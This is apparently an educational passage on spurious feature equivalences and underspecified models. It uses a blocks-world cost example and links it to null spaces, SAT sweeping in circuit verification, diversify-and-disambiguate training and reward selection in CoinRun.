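| Blocks on the table | 5, 4, 3 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, 1, 2 |

Hashing still misses features that equal sums of other features. To find these, we treat the table of states and features as a matrix, called the *data matrix*. Its *rank* is the largest number of linearly independent columns. Its *null space* contains every set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the features zero on all training states. The dimension of the null space is the number of columns minus the rank.

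On the training states, the columns for *f*, *g* (the number of blocks above A), *d* (the number directly on A) and *u* (the number higher up in A's tower) have rank 2, so their null space has two dimensions. Row reduction expresses each redundant column in terms of earlier ones. With the columns in the order *f*, *g*, *d*, *u*, it gives *g* = *f* and *u* = *f* − *d*, which are both spurious. With the order *d*, *u*, *g*, *f*, it gives *g* = *d* + *u*, which is true in every state, and *f* = *d* + *u*, which is spurious.

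Both lists describe the same null space, so a true relation can be missing from a list and still follow from two spurious ones. Testing each listed relation separately is therefore not enough. Suppose we add the state where A is clear and the other five blocks form a tower, so that *f* is 4 and the other three features are 0. The rank rises to 3, and the only relation left is *g* = *d* + *u*.

When there are more features than states, the null space always contains nonzero vectors, each of which is a linear relation among features that holds on every one of those states. For example, 10,444 features on 2,000 states leave a null space of at least 8,444 dimensions. That is far too many for a person to inspect, but a program can still check whether a new state breaks any of these relations.

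### Flagging a new state

The training rows for *f* and *g* are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). They vary along the direction (1, 1) but never along (1, −1), which is at right angles to it. The row for the tower of five splits into one part along each:

(4, 0) = (2, 2) + (2, −2)

The second part has length √(2² + 2²) = 4/√2, or about 2.83. For any state, the length is |*f* − *g*|/√2. A program can compute this length without knowing the correct answer for the state, and flag the state if the length exceeds rounding error. True equivalences never trigger the flag, because they hold in every possible state.

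A search can trigger the flag on its first step, because the separating state mentioned earlier, with *f* = 3 and *g* = 2, is one move from a training state and gives a length of 0.71.

A flagged prediction depends on something the training data did not determine, but it may still be right. In the earlier problem of collecting keys and coins, an even split happened to give the correct weights, yet a state with three keys and one coin would still raise a flag.

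Deleting one of the features also removes the warning. Without *g*, the row for the tower of five is just (4), which lies along the one direction that varied in training. To keep the warning, the planner has to keep the formula for *g* and compute it on new states, which uses up some of the time that deleting the feature saved.

### A warning from Bayesian variance

A Bayesian linear model, such as Gaussian process regression with a linear kernel, gives a similar warning in the units of the prediction. Suppose each weight has variance *v* before training. Training reduces the variance along directions that the data cover, but leaves it at *v* along (1, −1). A direction's contribution to the variance of a prediction is its own variance times the square of the state's component in that direction. The extra variance is therefore

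v · ((f − g)/√2)² = v(f − g)²/2

For the tower of five, this is 8*v*. If *v* and the noise variance are both 1, the model predicts a cost of 1.93 with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the true cost, 0, is within one standard deviation of the prediction. For the training state with one block on A, the standard deviation is only 0.26. A single ridge model with λ = 1 also predicts 1.93 for the tower of five, but gives no measure of uncertainty.

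The size of the warning depends on *v*, which the developer chooses. Retraining from random starting weights gave a weak warning earlier because those weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to a *v* of only 0.01.

### Proving an equivalence or finding a separating state

We can prove that two features are truly equivalent by induction over the rules of the problem. We show that the features agree in every starting state and that no legal action can make them differ.

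In every reachable state, for any number of blocks, the count *f* equals the number of blocks that have another block on top. The two counts agree at the start because each stacked block covers exactly one other. Moving a block from the table to a tower raises both counts by 1, and moving one from a tower to the table lowers both by 1. A move between towers changes neither.

The same proof attempt fails for *f* and *g*. From the training state with one block on A and four alone, putting one of those four on another raises *f* to 2 and leaves *g* at 1. The failed step therefore gives a state that separates the two features, one move away from the training data. A planner could also find this state by searching with "*f* differs from *g*" as the goal.

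If a search finds no state where the features differ, we know only that they agree on the states it covered. Even a complete search can miss a difference that appears only in larger problems, as the two-block problems showed.

### SAT sweeping in circuit design

Chip designers automated this kind of check long ago. They often restructure a circuit to make it smaller or faster, and then have to confirm that it still computes the same outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, describe the most common method, *SAT sweeping*. It relies on a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. The method has three steps:

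1. **Group by simulation.** Run the circuit on many random inputs and record the output of every gate. Gates with identical records form a group.
2. **Try to prove.** Working from the inputs towards the outputs, ask the solver for an input on which two gates in a group differ.
3. **Merge or split.** If the solver proves that no such input exists, merge the two gates. If it finds one, run the circuit on that input and split every group whose members now differ.

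The record of a gate's outputs plays the same role as a feature column. *x* and *y* are the inputs of this small circuit, and the simulation has tried only two of the four possible combinations:

| Gate | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 1 | *Counterexample:* x = 1, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x AND y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT (NOT x OR NOT y) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x OR y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three gates start in one group. The solver proves that the first two are always equal, so they are merged. It then compares the first and third and finds the counterexample in the last column, which removes the third gate from the group. In a large circuit, one counterexample can split many groups at once, so the solver doesn't have to test each of the separated pairs.

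The solver can also run out of time. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) distinguishes a timeout from a counterexample, because only a counterexample gives a reason to split a group. On one industrial arithmetic circuit, Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran about a million rounds of simulation in less than a tenth of a second. This left 113 candidate pairs, or 48 after they removed those with the same structure as an earlier pair. A leading SAT solver failed to settle 10 of the 48 within an hour each.

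A second method, which in effect covers every possible combination of input values, settled each of those 10 in under two and a half minutes. But its memory use doubles with each additional input, and it failed on 16 other pairs that the SAT solver handled almost instantly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose between the methods pair by pair. Checking feature equivalences in planning involves a similar choice, because listing all 4,051 arrangements of six blocks is easy but larger problems soon need a proof.

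Engineers also have to decide which inputs count as possible. Some gates are equal only on inputs that satisfy a constraint, such as two inputs always having the same value. *FORWORD* (2025) handles this case by giving one of the two inputs a random value and copying it to the other. Similarly, a test of planning features should use only legal states, or it will split features that are equivalent in every state that can occur.

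New tools still use sweeping. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers for circuit equivalence that use simulation to propose which signals are equal and refine the proposals with counterexamples. The solvers return "unknown" for circuits they can't handle.

### Proving equivalences together

The closest match to planning is a circuit with memory, whose next state depends on its current state and inputs. Two signals in such a circuit are equivalent if they agree in every state the circuit can reach from its starting state. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) uses simulation to propose equivalences, drops those that turn out to be false, and uses the rest to build a proof by induction.

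Induction can fail to prove a true equivalence on its own. In one of Seufert and Scholl's examples, a memory cell in the original circuit always equals the AND of two cells in the redesigned one. The induction includes a previous state in which the cells feeding the original cell are 0 and those feeding the redesigned pair are all 1, which would make the two sides differ at the next step. The circuit can't reach that state, because all cells start at 0 and the feeding cells always match too. Once Seufert and Scholl add the equivalence between the feeding cells, they can prove both equivalences together.

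A failed induction step therefore does not always give a usable separating state. The developer also has to check that some legal sequence of actions leads to that state. In the blocks example, this was immediately clear because the step began in a training state.

Seufert and Scholl's method also produces a certificate that a separate program can check. On their test circuits, it did far better than the general-purpose tool that won the latest hardware model checking competition. But the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

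### How one label repairs the blocks example

Before the repair, any weights with a sum of 1 fit the training data. Now label the tower of five with its true cost, 0. The weights have to satisfy two equations:

w_f + w_g = 1

4w_f + 0w_g = 0

The only solution is w_f = 0 and w_g = 1, which is correct for every state of this problem. Gradient descent now converges to it from any starting weights. If the goal were instead to put all the blocks on the table, the label would be 4 and the solution would be (1, 0). The two goals give this state different labels, so its label shows which goal is right.

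When the model has a penalty, a separating state affects the fit more if the features differ by more. With ridge regression and λ = 1, adding the tower of five gives weights of 0.05 for *f* and 0.88 for *g*. Adding the nearby state with *f* = 2, *g* = 1 and a cost of 1 instead gives 0.33 and 0.60, so the model still predicts 1.33 for the tower of five. The developer could also add several nearby states or weaken the penalty.

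A larger set of features usually needs more labels to determine its weights. One new state can split a large group of matching features, but it raises the rank of the data matrix by at most one. Suppose three features have identical columns in training and take the values 4, 0 and 2 on a new state. No two of them match any more, but one direction in their weights is still undetermined, so at least one more state that raises the rank is needed to determine all three weights.

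Finding a separating state also requires knowing the correct answer for it. Optimal planners can supply that answer only for fairly small problems, which is a reason to search those first.

### Training networks to disagree

We can't list every feature that a neural network might have learned, but we can look for other models that fit the data equally well. *DIVERSE* describes a search that adds small adjustable layers to a trained image classifier and looks for settings that keep its accuracy but change its predictions. If such settings exist, the data did not determine those predictions.

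Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use disagreement during training. Their network has a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads. Every head learns to predict the training labels. On a separate set of unlabelled examples, a penalty pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence, so that one head's answer reveals little about another's.

Training aims to make the heads' answers independent rather than opposite, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled data could rely on the same feature. An optional second penalty keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, which prevents a head from giving the same answer to every input.

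To choose a head, the program finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, a person labels them, and the program keeps the most accurate head. In the blocks example, one head might rely on *f* and another on *g*. Their predictions for the tower of five would be 4 and 0, so the program would select that tower for labelling early.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training images, waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled images also included the other two combinations. On the combination where each method was least accurate, their method reached 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better of two ordinary networks gave only 36.0 per cent, presumably because both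 relied on the background.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding the labelled examples to the training set, as in the blocks example, and retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network. With 128 labels, both methods did worse than their own method did with 4. This fits the earlier evidence that a network can go on relying on an easy feature when only a few examples contradict it. A linear model with ready-made features does not have this problem.

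Lee and colleagues also used the earlier task that pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph determined the correct answer. A model trained in the ordinary way did no better than chance on mixed pairs, while their method was right more than 75 per cent of the time, and one label was enough to choose the better head. A person who knew that the photograph mattered could also choose the right head without a separating example, because heat maps of a training image showed which head responded to the digit and which to the photograph.

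*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives more weight to whichever of a network's candidate prediction heads best fit a few labelled examples, without retraining the network. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains models to make different predictions on unlabelled data and finds that the resulting ensembles are less confident on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary ones. Like Bayesian variance, this lower confidence can serve as a warning before anyone supplies a label.

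### Two possible rewards in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm used the images the agent collected to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level.

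A person then looked at one typical image for each and chose the coin. After further training with the chosen reward function, the researchers tested the agent on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two reward functions, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Human choice between the two reward functions | 71.70% |

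The result without a human choice shows that an agent can sometimes do better by pursuing both goals, because collecting the coin does not prevent it from reaching the end afterwards. In other problems, the goals may conflict.

Armstrong and colleagues' best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, although they describe the problem as solved. They don't give a result for an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses were avoidable. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continue the work on complete coincidences in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They point out that much earlier research assumed that some labelled examples break the coincidence.

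### Several hypotheses without any labels

A more recent method needs no labels. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies *test-time adaptation*, in which a trained network adjusts to new, unlabelled data while in use. A common approach changes some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. But a network can be equally confident in a right answer and a wrong one, so confidence alone does not determine the best adjustment.

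One existing method, DeYO, was run five times on blurred photographs, with a different random seed each time. The final uncertainty scores were almost identical, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent.

Their own method adjusts three copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and leaves the other layers unchanged. In the version that usually worked best, a penalty discourages the copies from responding to the same changes in the image. The method then combines the three copies' predictions. The table compares average accuracy on two datasets with misleading colours or backgrounds:

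| Dataset | DeYO alone | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 76.88% | 79.21% | 81.33% |
| Birds and backgrounds | 86.47% | 87.87% | 89.21% |

About half of each improvement comes from using three copies and the rest from the penalty. The bird results cannot be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured accuracy on the worst combination.

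On a mixture of 15 kinds of image damage, the new method was the most accurate on one network but not on another. On the first, it reached 61.4 per cent accuracy, against 57.8 for an older method called SAR. On the second, it reached 34.4 per cent, up from 31.4 with DeYO, but SAR reached 38.1. Running three copies also takes about three times as much computation as running one.

Combining hypotheses can make predictions more stable without identifying the right hypothesis. In the blocks example, averaging a model that uses only *f* with one that uses only *g* gives the two features equal weight. The averaged model predicts 2 for the tower of five, which is the original error.

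### When these methods fail

Disagreement on unlabelled data helps only if those data include cases that separate the features. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) explains that without such cases, no unlabelled example could contradict the spurious feature. When the coincidence is structural, as it is between *f* and *g*, the unlabelled data therefore have to come from a different source.

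*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the mix of unlabelled examples matters. The researchers used the pairs of digits and photographs, and varied how often the digit matched the correct answer in the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the digit matched half the time. The method from *Agree to Disagree*, which pushes each new model to disagree with earlier ones as much as possible, worked best when the digit never matched. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix differed from its best one. Both methods fell to chance accuracy as the digit came closer to always matching.

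A developer usually doesn't know this mix in advance, because measuring it takes labels. The network's design and earlier training also matter, and the second-best choice of these lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on standard image tests. Training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always choose the best hypothesis available, so these losses arose before the choice. If none of the hypotheses uses the right feature, using labels to choose among them can't produce one that does.

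The same is true in the blocks example if the planner has deleted *g*. After we label the tower of five, *f* has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the costs are 1, 2, 3 and 0. With the best single weight, 0.47, the model still predicts a higher cost for the tower of five (1.87) than for the state one move from the goal (0.47). However, the smallest possible squared error on the training set has risen from 0 to 7.47, which exposes the problem. As in Bonet and Geffner's learning loop, the developer then has to rebuild the pool of features with the new state included.
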